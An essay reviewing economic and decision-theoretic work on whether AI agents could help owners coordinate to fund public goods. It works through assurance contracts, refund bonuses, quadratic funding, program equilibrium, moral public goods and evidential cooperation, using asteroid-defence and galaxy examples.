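Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that bargaining among competing firms would fail even if it cost nothing. In their model, firms replace workers with AI to save money, but the laid-off workers then buy less from every firm. Limiting layoffs is therefore a public good for the firms.

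Under the paper's illustrative costs, a task costs 1 in wages or 0.3 with AI, so automating it saves a firm 0.7. It also reduces demand by 0.35, but if there are ten firms, the one that automates loses only 0.035. Each further task is harder to automate, so firms acting alone stop at 66.5% of their tasks. Their combined profit would be highest at 35%. If five of the firms formed a coalition, its members would still automate 52.5%.

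Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give several reasons why all ten wouldn't reach an agreement and keep it:

- Automating more pays whatever the other firms do, so each would break a promise that wasn't binding.
- The harm from any one firm is spread too thinly for a rival to negotiate over it.
- Firms can't observe how much their rivals automate.
- Automation is hard to reverse, so the threat of retaliation is weak.

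They also consider AI agents that bargain for workers. Severance pay would discourage some layoffs, but much of the harm from layoffs falls on rival firms, and a firm's own workers can't bargain on those firms' behalf.

They conclude that the obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs. That seems too strong, since the difficulty of observing rivals is a transaction cost that AI auditors might remove. But even with perfect auditors and binding contracts, a firm in the model can gain by staying out. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit rises by 1.2% of its original wage bill if nobody signs and by 6.1% if all ten firms do. If only nine sign, the tenth firm's profit rises by 10%. The payoffs imply that a member gains by leaving any coalition of more than three firms, and a coalition of three would achieve only about 7% of the needed reduction in average automation.

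So their pessimism holds up even if AI makes contracts cheap to enforce, but in that case mainly for the reason Dixit and Olson gave. The argument also depends on laid-off workers losing income. If those workers moved into better-paid jobs, automation would help rival firms, and firms would automate too little.

### Whether an owner can walk away

AI agents should remove most of the bargaining costs that Krier describes. They could find everyone who would benefit from an asteroid defence system, draft a contract and check that the signatories pay. They could also hold a lottery to decide who pays. An owner would still have a reason to stay out, because it could benefit without paying. Whether it could free-ride in this way depends largely on whether it could credibly commit to refusing.

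Frequent bargaining helps if refusals aren't final. Ellingsen and Paltseva report that the outcome in their model becomes fully efficient if there are enough rounds of negotiation, joining is permanent, and owners who refuse can change their minds. AI agents could hold thousands of rounds in an afternoon. In the asteroid example, 999 owners were willing to wait for the last one if waiting cost each of them less than 0.02. At an interest rate of 5%, they could wait almost two days.

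But Ellingsen and Paltseva don't think this makes the Coase theorem hold. They argue that participation is voluntary only if a party can leave the negotiations and not come back. AI could make that easier too. An owner could order its AI to ignore every offer about asteroid defence for a month, and publish the order in a form that others can verify. The other owners would each lose about 0.33 by waiting a month, so they would do better to build without that owner. A loyal AI would follow the order, and might have suggested it. If most owners did the same, nobody would be left to build the defence.

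The other owners could also try to commit themselves, for instance by refusing to build unless everyone pays. Ellingsen and Paltseva cite work on bargaining in which two parties who can both commit perfectly may each demand the whole gain and so fail to agree. Promising to pay if enough others do is less aggressive, and may be a better use of the ability to commit.

Enforcement is also harder when the owners are states. Krier acknowledges that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no outside authority can enforce contracts with the state. He hopes that AI monitoring would make broken promises more visible and more damaging to those who break them. Monitoring could show that a state had stopped paying for asteroid defence, but it couldn't force the state to resume. Dixit and Olson describe a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency, but no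 world government exists to apply it to states.

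## Contracts that take effect only if enough others pay

In an assurance contract, each signer pledges an amount and must pay it only if total pledges reach a stated threshold. Many crowdfunding sites work this way.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the appeal of such contracts with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A half-built dike is useless. A resident who helps to finish it gains 900, one who stays at home while the others finish it gains 950, and one who works alone loses 100. So residents may stay at home either to avoid wasting their effort or to free-ride. If the mayor announces that work will start only when enough people turn up, nobody can lose 100, but a resident who stays at home while enough others come still gains 950 instead of 900.

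### When everyone has to sign

The mayor can also prevent free-riding by starting work only if everyone in town agrees to pay. One refusal would then stop the work, so everyone is pivotal, as the two owners who each pledged 75 were in an earlier example. The thousand owners could sign a similar contract for asteroid defence.

The contract is fragile because a single refusal stops it from taking effect, as with any weakest-link good. An owner may refuse by mistake, or because whoever wrote the contract misjudged what the owner wants.

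Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, because someone who expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by signing. Tabarrok points out that a town of 25 has over 33 million equilibria, and the residents build the dike in only one of them.

### When nine in ten are enough

A lower threshold lets the contract take effect even if some people refuse. Forethought models 1,000 people who each decide whether to pledge $1 to a shared good, without knowing what the others will do. Each values a dollar spent on the good as much as one cent of private spending. The contract takes effect if at least 900 sign, and any money beyond $900 is wasted. Success is worth $9 to each person, so a signer gains $8 after paying $1, and a non-signer gains the full $9.

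Everyone signing isn't an equilibrium, because any one person could keep the dollar and still get the $9. In the symmetric equilibrium, people sign with a probability p that makes signing and refusing equally attractive. Let X be the number of the other 999 people who sign. A signature gains $8 if X is exactly 899 and wastes $1 if X is 900 or more, so

8 × Pr(X = 899) = Pr(X ≥ 900)

This gives p ≈ 89.5%. A signature then has a 3.6% chance of being pivotal and a 29% chance of being unnecessary, and both sides of the equation come to about 29 cents. The contract succeeds about 33% of the time. Each person expects to gain about $2.60, compared with $8 if everyone signed.

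Forethought also considers 100 million people. If they value the good at 0.1% of private spending, success is worth $90,000 to each of them, and the contract goes through 99% of the time. If they value it at only 0.001%, each signer would still gain about $900 for $1, but Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%. (Solving its equation gives about 0.1%, which is hardly better.)

The contract fails because the number of signers is very unlikely to land exactly on the threshold. Even if each person signed with a probability of 90%, a signature would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of deciding whether the contract takes effect. A gain of $900 would then be worth about 12 cents on average, while the signer would have an even chance of wasting $1. So people sign slightly less often, and in equilibrium the contract falls on average about 9,000 signatures short of the 90 million needed.

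The asteroid contract also usually fails if 900 of the thousand owners must sign. Each signer pays about 22 for protection worth 100, but in equilibrium each owner signs with a probability of about 88%, and the contract succeeds about 2% of the time. AI agents could choose the 900 owners by lottery, as in the participation game, but then every chosen owner would have to sign, which makes it a unanimous contract again.

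### Paying signers when the contract fails

Tabarrok's solution is to pay the signers if the contract fails. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Suppose an entrepreneur offers to build it if all ten pay $80, and to give each signer a $5 bonus if anyone refuses. You gain $20 by signing if the other nine sign, and $5 if someone else refuses. You gain nothing by refusing in either case. Signing is therefore best whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy, so Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract.

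In equilibrium everyone signs and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus, which can therefore be tiny. An entrepreneur with no rivals could charge almost $100, but Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards $80.

The bonus removes the self-fulfilling pessimism. It doesn't stop a single mistaken refusal from sinking the contract, and the entrepreneur then owes nine bonuses as well. If the contract needs only nine signers, signing is no longer dominant, because someone who expects nine others to sign does better to refuse. (For a good like a toll bridge, which can exclude people who don't sign, signing stays dominant at any threshold.)

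Forethought doubts that a bonus would help much with a 90% threshold, because people free-ride in the hope that the contract succeeds, and the bonus is paid only if it fails. Whether a bonus helps depends on who funds it. In the case where signers would gain $900 for $1, a 20-cent bonus from an outside backer would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to about 25%, but the backer should expect to pay out about $14 million. If the backer recovered this money by charging signers more whenever the contract succeeded, the higher price would cancel the effect of the bonus and return the chance of success to about 0.1%.

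#### When values are private

Tabarrok also considers the case where each person knows only what the good is worth to them. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the entrepreneur does best by requiring about half of the people to sign, and the contract then succeeds about half the time.

Tabarrok wrote that the entrepreneur's expected profit rises in proportion to the number of people, N. A post called *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* corrects this, and shows that it rises only with the square root of N. The profit comes entirely from the chance that a signer is pivotal, which shrinks as the group grows. For a good that costs nothing to produce, the formula gives these results:

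| People | Total value of the good | Most the contract raises on average | Fraction of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 200 | 0.04% |

If each of the thousand owners valued asteroid defence at somewhere between 0 and 200, such a contract would raise at most about 1,260 on average towards the cost of 20,000. An entrepreneur who had to break even could therefore build the system at most about 6% of the time.

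The problem disappears if everyone's value is known to exceed a high enough minimum. When values range from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the entrepreneur can charge everyone 0.999, require every signature, and raise nearly N. For the asteroid contract, it would be enough to know that every owner values the system at more than 20.

#### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested bonuses on groups of ten students. A project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own value. For two minutes, the students could see the pledges so far and add to their own, but they couldn't withdraw what they had pledged.

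| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Without bonuses, projects that started slowly tended to collapse, apparently because students took low early pledges as a sign that others were free-riding. The bonuses helped mainly with this problem. When they were available for the full two minutes, many students waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some projects just missed the target. Limiting the bonuses to the first minute also made them cheaper.

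In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok concludes from these and related experiments that refund bonuses work. That seems right for small groups and projects worth much more than they cost. The ten students valued a project at 600 on average, twice its cost, and even the least valuable project was worth 469. The square-root rule matters most in much larger groups.

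Ordinary refunds may matter less than one would expect. In an experiment reported in *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025), almost every group reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised average contributions only slightly. Contributions had some value even below the threshold, so people had less to lose if a campaign failed.

### Quadratic funding

The contracts so far try to raise the whole cost from the people who benefit. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, instead propose using outside money to multiply small contributions. If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on up to c_N, the good receives

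F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √c_N)²

An outside fund pays the difference between F and the sum of the contributions. Clancy's *Optimal Kickstarter* gives an example in which everyone contributes $9. The fund pays $18 if there are two contributors, $54 if there are three, and $87,318 if there are 99.

The formula makes each contributor's incentive match the benefit to the group. When an owner adds a little to its contribution c, the good's total funding F rises by √F/√c times that amount. The owner keeps adding until its marginal benefit from the good, MB, times √F/√c equals 1, so √c = MB × √F. Summing over all owners gives √F = (sum of all MBs) × √F. The marginal benefits therefore add up to 1, the cost of another unit, which is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount.

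However, most of the money comes from an outside fund. With N equal contributors, their payments cover only 1/N of the total. To raise 20,000 for asteroid defence, each of the thousand owners would give 0.02, and the fund would supply the other 19,980. Filling the fund is itself a public good, since each owner would rather let others do it. Forethought doesn't see where the money would come from without taxes. The design suits a government or philanthropist that already has money and wants to know which goods people value.

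The design is also open to fraud. An owner who gives 9 under one name attracts nothing from the fund, but splitting the 9 equally among nine false names attracts 72. AI agents could make false identities easier to create, though the agents may also get better at detecting them. Buterin and colleagues say that variants of the design can help protect against collusion and limit the cost.

### A rule for giving without a contract

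Owners could also adopt a norm for how much to give. *Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano 2020) proposes that you give 100 times what you would personally gain if the good had 1% more funding. If you get $1,000 a year of value from Wikipedia and would get another 10 cents if it had 1% more money, you would give $10 a year under this norm.

Suppose there are a thousand owners, and 1% more of a good is always worth 0.2 to each of them. Each gives 20, for a total of 20,000, which is the efficient amount. Owners acting alone would supply only 20 in total.

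The rule works in general because each owner pays its own marginal benefit times the total supply. At the efficient amount, the marginal benefits add up to 1, so the payments exactly cover the cost. Owners don't need to publish their preferences, since they can take turns adjusting their gifts until the total settles. But this process can fail for goods such as the dike, where the first few contributions achieve little and later ones achieve more.

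Christiano also proves that newcomers can't make a community that follows the rule worse off, even if they lie about what they want. If they pretend not to care, the newcomers free-ride while the community carries on as before. If they exaggerate, the supply rises, and the original members' benefits increase by at least as much as their payments.

Christiano acknowledges that the rule gives nobody a selfish reason to follow it and that others can't easily check whether someone is complying. A selfish owner's AI might calculate the right gift and then advise against making it. The rule could still help owners who are willing to cooperate but don't know their fair share.

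### What the impossibility results rule out

Christiano's payments match those in the Lindahl scheme, in which owners pay according to their marginal benefits. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) shows that owners may refuse to join a mechanism that produces the Lindahl result, however it works internally.

In one of their examples, A has 3 units to spend and B has 4. A's utility is x + 2 ln G and B's is x + 3 ln G, where x is that person's private spending and G is the supply of the public good. If both join the contract, A pays 2 and B pays 3, so G is 5.

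| | Utility if both join | Utility if it stays out and the other joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.22 | 5.20 |
| B | 5.83 | 6.08 |

With two owners, each would rather stay out if the other joins. Saijo and Yamato prove that with utilities of this form, at least one owner always prefers to stay out when all the others join. With the utility function ln x + a ln G, full participation can work in small groups but fails once there are enough owners.

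Forethought cites a related proof by Saijo and Yamato as a reason for pessimism about voluntary mechanisms, but notes that it covers only some mechanisms with a single round. The 2008 theorems also cover only mechanisms in which owners decide once, at the same time, whether to join, and those who join then get the amount of the good that is efficient for them, however many others stayed out. A unanimous contract doesn't meet this last condition, because it builds nothing if anyone refuses. The theorems also don't imply that the supply will be zero, since B still buys 3 units if A stays out.

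Owners may also join if they expect that their refusal would lead others to refuse. With a thousand equal owners, Saijo and Yamato's formula implies that an owner does better by staying out unless at least 632 of the other 999 would also leave. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if a refusal would cause most of the other members to leave, though not necessarily all of them.

#### Private information in large groups

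Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study groups that must agree unanimously on a project when only each member knows what it is worth to them. If the members' values are independent, then under mild conditions the chance that they agree to an efficient project falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the project is worth its cost.

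Someone who values the project highly can claim to value it less and ask to pay less. To discourage this, the group has to make the project less likely when people report low values. But in a large group, one person's report can hardly change the project's chances, so it is hard to charge anyone much more than the lowest value a person could plausibly place on it.

This problem is worse when the cost of the good grows faster with the population. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, explain that Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies when the cost rises in proportion to the population, while Hellwig (2003) shows that the problem fades when the cost stays fixed. Xi and Xie find that the chance of providing the good falls to zero if the cost grows faster than the square root of the population, and can approach one if it grows more slowly.

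An asteroid defence system costs the same however many people it protects. If each owner valued it at anything from 0 to 200, Tabarrok's contract could raise 20,000 on average once there were about 250,000 owners. The cost of giving everyone a vaccine rises with the population, too fast for the contract to cover.

Kambhampati (2026) finds the same pattern under different assumptions in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*. A profit-seeking firm doesn't know how likely customers are to value a public good highly, so it plans for the worst cases first. In a large population with a constant cost per person, the firm is likely to provide the good only if nearly everyone values it highly. The same caution leads to efficient results when the firm auctions a private good.

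### What changes when owners can read each other's AI

Mailath and Postlewaite's problem goes away if the group can observe what everyone wants. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* suggests, in a comment by its author, that very capable AI might help by predicting people's preferences better and by letting agents show their code to one another.

Predictions can be approximate. For a unanimous asteroid contract, they need only establish that each owner values the system at more than 20. But an owner that expects to pay more if it seems keen has a reason to hide its preferences, and a loyal AI would help it do so.

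Open code makes conditional promises credible. Each owner submits a program that can read the others' programs before deciding whether to pay. In the earlier example of two owners and a small defence system, A could submit a program that pays only if B's program is identical. If B submits the same program, both pay and gain 25. If B submits anything else, A's program doesn't pay, so B can't gain by switching. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of solution "program equilibrium" in 2004. It doesn't need a court, which could make it useful between states.

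Requiring identical programs is fragile, since a harmless difference in wording would stop both from paying. Researchers have designed programs that instead search for a proof that the other side will cooperate. Owners would also need to know that the code they read is the code that will run. It is also an equilibrium for both owners to submit programs that never pay, since neither gains by switching alone.

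With a thousand owners, the choice of threshold matters again. If the programs pay only when all thousand match, one faulty program stops the rest from paying. If they pay when 900 match, open code lets each owner see whether its payment is needed, which removes the guesswork that made the 90% contract fail so often. But up to a hundred owners can then free-ride by submitting programs that never pay, and every owner would prefer to be among them.

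### Owners who change what they want

Readable preferences also give owners a new way to free-ride. Suppose A alters its own values so that it no longer cares about a public good, and lets everyone verify this. The contract's organiser can see that A would refuse to pay, so they leave A out and ask the other 999 owners to pay slightly more. A saves 20 and still gets a good worth 100 by its original values. Forethought points out that every owner has the same incentive, and that if they all act on it, nobody will pay for the good.

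The organiser could respond by promising in advance to include everyone who has ever cared about the good, and to build nothing if any of them refuses. A would then gain nothing by altering its values, because it would refuse and the deal would collapse. But the organiser would need a reliable record of what owners used to want, and would have to make the promise before A changes its values. Forethought describes the result as a commitment race between organisers and potential funders. If an owner's values have already changed when the organiser makes the promise, nobody gets the good.

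People can't rewrite their values at will today, though a firm can rewrite its charter. Even with better technology, it might be hard to stop caring about asteroid strikes, since an altered owner would presumably still want to live. It seems easier to stop caring about goods that an owner values only for moral reasons, such as a flourishing civilisation in a distant galaxy. But the altered owner would make all its later decisions by its new values, so an owner with strong moral commitments might not want to hand its wealth to a future self that doesn't share them.

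Forethought suspects these problems may have no solution and prefers governments that can tax. It is less sure about mechanisms with several rounds, which it spent less time investigating.

### Contracts with several rounds

Tabarrok left contracts with several rounds to future work. If the first contract fails, the entrepreneur learns which people value the good enough to sign, and could design a second contract for them. But people who foresee this might refuse the first offer to look uninterested.

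The thousand owners could also pay in instalments, each contributing 1 in each of twenty rounds and stopping if too many of them miss a payment. An owner who skipped a round would save only 1 and might lose the rest of the project. But the owners would have to decide how many missed payments to tolerate. If they stop after the first, one mistake ends the project, and if they allow a hundred, owners can take turns free-riding. The last round is also a problem, because skipping it puts no later payments at risk.

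Cason and colleagues' experiment partly tests this idea, because students could watch the pledges come in and respond to them. But the students were in groups of ten, had two minutes, and couldn't read one another's plans or bind themselves in advance to refuse. Large groups of AI agents that could do both might behave quite differently.

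## Goods that owners value for moral reasons

Asteroid defence protects the people who pay for it, but owners may also want things that don't benefit them personally, such as an end to poverty in a country they will never visit or happy civilisations in a distant galaxy. If many people want such a thing to exist for moral reasons, it is a moral public good. Nobody can exclude anyone from it, because someone who wants poverty to end gets what they want whether or not they paid.

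Forethought's possible examples of goods that owners value for moral reasons include poverty relief, art, scientific inquiry and animal welfare, though it acknowledges that the category is fuzzy. A person can want to prevent extinction both to survive and so that future people will exist. The category excludes warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving, because only the giver feels it. Moral reasons should matter more as owners get richer and acquire resources further away, because they will get little personal use out of distant galaxies.

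### Nobles and peasants

Christiano illustrated the idea in 2020 with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants combined. Welfare is logarithmic in income.

A dollar therefore does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. Giving away a dollar is worth only a hundredth as much to a noble as keeping it, so no noble would give voluntarily. But if a law made every noble give a dollar, the peasants would receive $1,000, which each noble would value as much as $10 of their own, so all the nobles would vote for the law.

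In Christiano's example, the nobles' favourite income tax rate is about 45%, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone. This rate leaves the two classes with equal total incomes. Christiano says the nobles prefer a 90% tax, but this is true only in comparison with no tax, and the preference is slight. The 90% tax cuts a noble's income to about a tenth and raises a peasant's about tenfold, and these changes nearly cancel on a logarithmic scale. Christiano thinks the argument supports rates around 50%, not 99%.

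The economist Milton Friedman had made the same argument decades earlier in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but not without that assurance. He thought public pressure could provide it in small communities, but much less easily in large, impersonal ones.

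Friedman was a famous opponent of big government and considered private charity in many ways the best response to poverty. He still accepted this argument as a reason for the state to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. He saw no way to set that minimum except by how much tax most people were willing to impose on themselves. Forethought notes the irony that Christiano was partly answering Friedman's son David, who had argued that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, someone kind will do it without the state.

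### Objections to the kingdom

Nobles with a wide range of concern for the peasants would support the tax but not give on their own, though one commenter suspected that Christiano had picked a level of concern that happened to produce this result. Nobles would oppose any tax if they cared a tenth as much about the peasants as those in his example do, and would start giving on their own only if they cared more than a hundred times as much. The top of this range is a thousand times the bottom because there are a thousand nobles. Christiano puts the equivalent ratio in the modern United States at more than a million.

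The best tax depends more on how nobles feel about one another. If a noble cares equally about themselves, the nobles as a class and the peasants as a class, the best tax falls to about 27%. If they care about the nobles as a class ten times as much as they care about the peasants, they want no tax.

Another commenter objected that real nobles got rich by taking from peasants, so they could just take less. Christiano agreed that he should have chosen a different example. The source of the nobles' money doesn't change the arithmetic, though it might affect whether the tax is just.

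It is harder to explain why people don't behave more like these nobles. If voters treat global poverty as a moral public good, large countries should give a larger fraction of their income in aid than small ones, because an American who votes for a 1% aid budget moves far more money than a Luxembourger who does, at a similar personal cost. But a commenter pointed out that the biggest donors relative to national income were the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden, at about 0.9% each. Rich countries have an unenforced aid target of 0.7%, and their aid has fallen as a fraction of income since 1960.

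Small countries may top the list partly by chance, since there are more of them and their populations are less varied. Christiano replied that countries coordinate badly on most things, so the lack of a binding aid treaty is weak evidence about what people want. He conceded that Americans don't want to spend very much on aid. The commenter suspected that many donors mainly want to be seen as good. If so, they would gain little from a scheme that ended poverty without giving them credit, and Christiano's argument would apply to fewer people than it seems to.

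### A million galaxies

Forethought's model is set in a future where a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values their own private project a thousand times as much as the shared good, and cares nothing for other people's projects. They value both linearly, so twice as much is twice as good.

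If a million people each fill one galaxy with their own project, each gets a result they value at 1. If they all switch to a shared good that each values a thousandth as much per galaxy, each benefits from all million galaxies, for a total value of 1,000. Each person is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become less selfish.

Free-riding still pays, but only slightly. Someone who keeps their own galaxy while the other 999,999 people switch gets about 1,001 instead of 1,000.

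Most discussions of moral trade concern people who want different things. One person might want a galaxy full of pleasure and another a galaxy full of freedom, so each adds a little of what the other likes. Forethought points out that even a perfect trade of this kind can only double what two people get. To make everyone a hundred times better off, a hundred people would need to find something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. A shared good avoids this difficulty because everyone already wants the same thing.

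#### Who pays for the shared good

A second version of the model adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion in total, and each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is the person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is their spending on private projects, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Forethought compares three ways of dividing and controlling the money:

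| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler with all the money | $400 | $100 trillion, less $400 | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The first $400 spent on basics adds more utility per dollar than any other spending. After that, a dollar spent on private projects adds 0.025 units of utility, and a dollar spent on basics adds less. A dollar spent on the shared good adds only 0.000000000005 units, so neither a ruler nor an owner acting alone buys any.

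If the owners coordinate, each gives another dollar when the others do, and the shared good gets $10 billion. That adds 0.05 to each owner's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on private projects. Each owner therefore spends $100 on basics and the remaining $9,900 on the shared good, and their utility rises from 260 to 505.

The result depends sharply on the number of owners. Each owner here values private projects five billion times as much as the shared good, so a coordinated group of four billion owners would spend nothing on the shared good, while a group of six billion would spend everything on it except the money for basics. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. It concludes that spreading resources widely could matter a lot, provided the owners can coordinate.

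Once a group is large enough, someone who cares only slightly about the shared good funds it almost as generously as a committed altruist would. The content of the shared good then matters more than how much people care about it.

### When the answer changes

These examples depend heavily on linear preferences, which Forethought gives several reasons to expect. People who become extremely rich will soon have all the basics they want, as the ruler did after $400, and will spend the rest on whatever they never tire of. People with linear preferences should also be more willing to trade safe resources near Earth for larger but riskier ones far away, so they may end up owning most of the universe. And if the universe already contains far more good than one person can add, each addition should be worth about as much as the last.

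Now suppose that both private projects and the shared good have diminishing returns. For instance, a thousand owners have total wealth of one million, and each has utility √x + 0.1√g, where x is now all of an owner's private spending. Forethought's equations give these results:

| Who decides | Spending on the shared good |
|---|---|
| A thousand equal owners acting alone | 10 |
| One ruler | 9,901 |
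| A thousand equal owners who coordinate | 909,091 |

The ruler funds far more than owners acting alone because one person's private wants are easier to satisfy than a thousand people's. After spending 990,000 on themselves, the ruler gains so little from another unit of private spending that they start to prefer funding the shared good. An owner with only 1,000 still has private purchases they want much more. So spreading wealth among people who can't coordinate makes the shortfall worse, as in the earlier N-owner formula.

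A coordinated group usually funds more than a ruler does, but it can fund less if people want only a fixed amount of private spending. Suppose each person wants exactly 1 unit of private spending and values a unit of the shared good at 0.0005 of a private unit. With total wealth of 10,000, a ruler keeps 1 and gives 9,999. If a thousand coordinated owners hold that wealth instead and each contributes 1 unit, each values the combined 1,000 units at only 0.5 of a private unit. They therefore satisfy their private wants first and together give 9,000. If they valued the shared good more than twice as much, they would give all 10,000.

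#### People who give a fixed fraction

Some people might spend the same fraction of their wealth on shared goods whatever those goods cost. They wouldn't give more under a coordination scheme that made each dollar buy ten billion times as much. The distribution of wealth wouldn't change the total given either, since rich and poor would give the same percentage.

People's current giving fits this assumption better than it fits linear preferences. Americans, for example, steadily give about 2% of their income. Forethought adds that people rarely give a larger fraction of their income when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought.

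Forethought shows how this could happen if a person has a selfish side and an altruistic side that bargain over the budget. But in that model the altruistic side cares about the person's own gift, not the total that everyone gives. This makes the gift more like a private good, as with warm glow. People who behave this way when they donate might still vote for a plan that changes the total, so donors' habits are only weak evidence of how owners would respond to an offer to coordinate.

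Christiano has another reason to doubt that people weigh themselves against others at a fixed rate. Someone who cares about their own welfare more than ten million times as much as a stranger's should hardly ever donate. Someone who cares less than that about themselves should be willing to give up their whole future to make everyone else's life slightly better. Most people fit neither description. They give a little, much as they would chip in for a local park, and Christiano thinks they see charity as doing their part in a joint project. If so, that is encouraging for coordination, but we still don't know how much they would agree to contribute.

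### Cooperation without enforcement

The contracts and taxes that could bind owners need someone to check who has contributed. Under evidential cooperation, an owner contributes without enforcement because its choice is evidence of what similar decision-makers elsewhere will choose.

The idea relies on a dispute about rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives you the best evidence of good results, even if it doesn't cause them. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* explains the difference with a version of the prisoner's dilemma from the philosopher David Lewis. Two prisoners must each decide, in isolation, whether to inform on the other:

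- If both stay silent, each gets $1,000,000.
- If both inform, each gets $1,000.
- If only one informs, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Whatever the other prisoner does, you get $1,000 more by informing, so you should inform according to causal decision theory. But if the two of you think alike, your silence is evidence that the other prisoner is also silent. According to evidential decision theory, you should then stay silent if there is more than a 50.05% chance that you both make the same choice.

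The paper applies this to large elections. A single vote almost never decides the result, but your decision to vote is evidence that people like you will vote too. The same reasoning could work for the asteroid fund. A payment of 20 brings its payer only 0.1. But if one owner's paying makes each of the other 999 owners 20 percentage points more likely to have paid, an owner who pays can expect about 200 extra payments. Together with its own payment, these are worth slightly more to the owner than the 20 it spends. Owners who take advice from copies of the same AI might well be this similar.

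#### Partners in a large universe

Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends the argument to people and civilisations that we can never contact. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains huge numbers of agents who reason much as we do. Forethought argues that whether you should fund a shared good then depends on this ratio:

(correlated agents who share your view of the shared good) / (correlated agents who want your private project)

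An agent counts for less if your decision is weaker evidence about theirs. You also count yourself once on each line. If you value your private project a thousand times as much as the shared good, you should fund the shared good when the ratio is above a thousand.

Suppose a million agents elsewhere want the same shared good as you, and each is 1 percentage point more likely to fund it if you do. Your decision to fund it then corresponds to an expected 10,000 more of them funding it. If nobody else wants your private project, each dollar you move from that project to the shared good corresponds to about $10,000 for the shared good, so you should pay. Forethought thinks the real figure could be more than $10³⁰.

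Free-riding no longer looks attractive, because keeping your money is evidence that the others are keeping theirs. Even someone who ruled the whole Earth would have a reason to contribute, because there may be many rulers on other planets who face the same choice. In the earlier table, such a ruler had nobody to coordinate with and gave nothing.

#### How similar the partners are

The ratio could also be small. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the example above, suppose that 10,000 of the million agents also want your private project, and that each of these is 50 points more likely to choose as you do. They add about 5,000 to both lines, and the ratio drops from 10,000 to about 3. Keeping your galaxy is then the better choice.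 Forethought's authors disagree about how closely values and ways of reasoning go together, and so about the size of the ratio.

Thinking about the correlation can also weaken it. If you contribute only because you have worked through this argument, your choice is little evidence of what agents who have never considered it will do. The agents whose choices correlate with yours are then those who reason about correlations roughly as you do, and there may be far fewer of them.

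In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden finds that evidential reasoners will sometimes give something up to learn whom they resemble. But partners who can't communicate must also guess what the others value. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which the parties must settle on the same compromise without knowing each other's values or circumstances. Human owners might guess wrong and choose a shared good that most of their partners don't want.

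#### The causal objection and the wager

Causal decision theorists reject this approach because your choice can't change what agents in another galaxy do. Whatever those agents do, you lose something by giving up your private project and get almost nothing back. Evidential reasoners answer that people who follow their theory tend to end up richer, as the two silent prisoners do. Causal theorists reply that those people had better opportunities, and that a prisoner whose partner stays silent would always have done even better by informing.

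MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that people who still find causal decision theory more convincing should hedge between it and evidential decision theory, giving more weight to whichever has more at stake. In their main example, box A holds one dose of a life-saving cure. Box B holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor predicted that you would take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, which saves one extra life. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only box B, which saves 8.8 more lives on average.

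If you are 99% confident in causal decision theory, you should take both boxes. But distant agents facing similar choices increase the advantage of taking only box B under evidential decision theory, without changing the causal calculation. If taking only box B raises your probability that each of them does the same by 1 percentage point, 1,025 such agents are enough that you should take only box B.

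The wager assumes an altruist who cares about lives wherever they are. An owner that wants only its own private project gains nothing when strangers elsewhere are cured. But the argument could apply to even a fairly selfish owner if it values a shared good, because it benefits when strangers fund that good.

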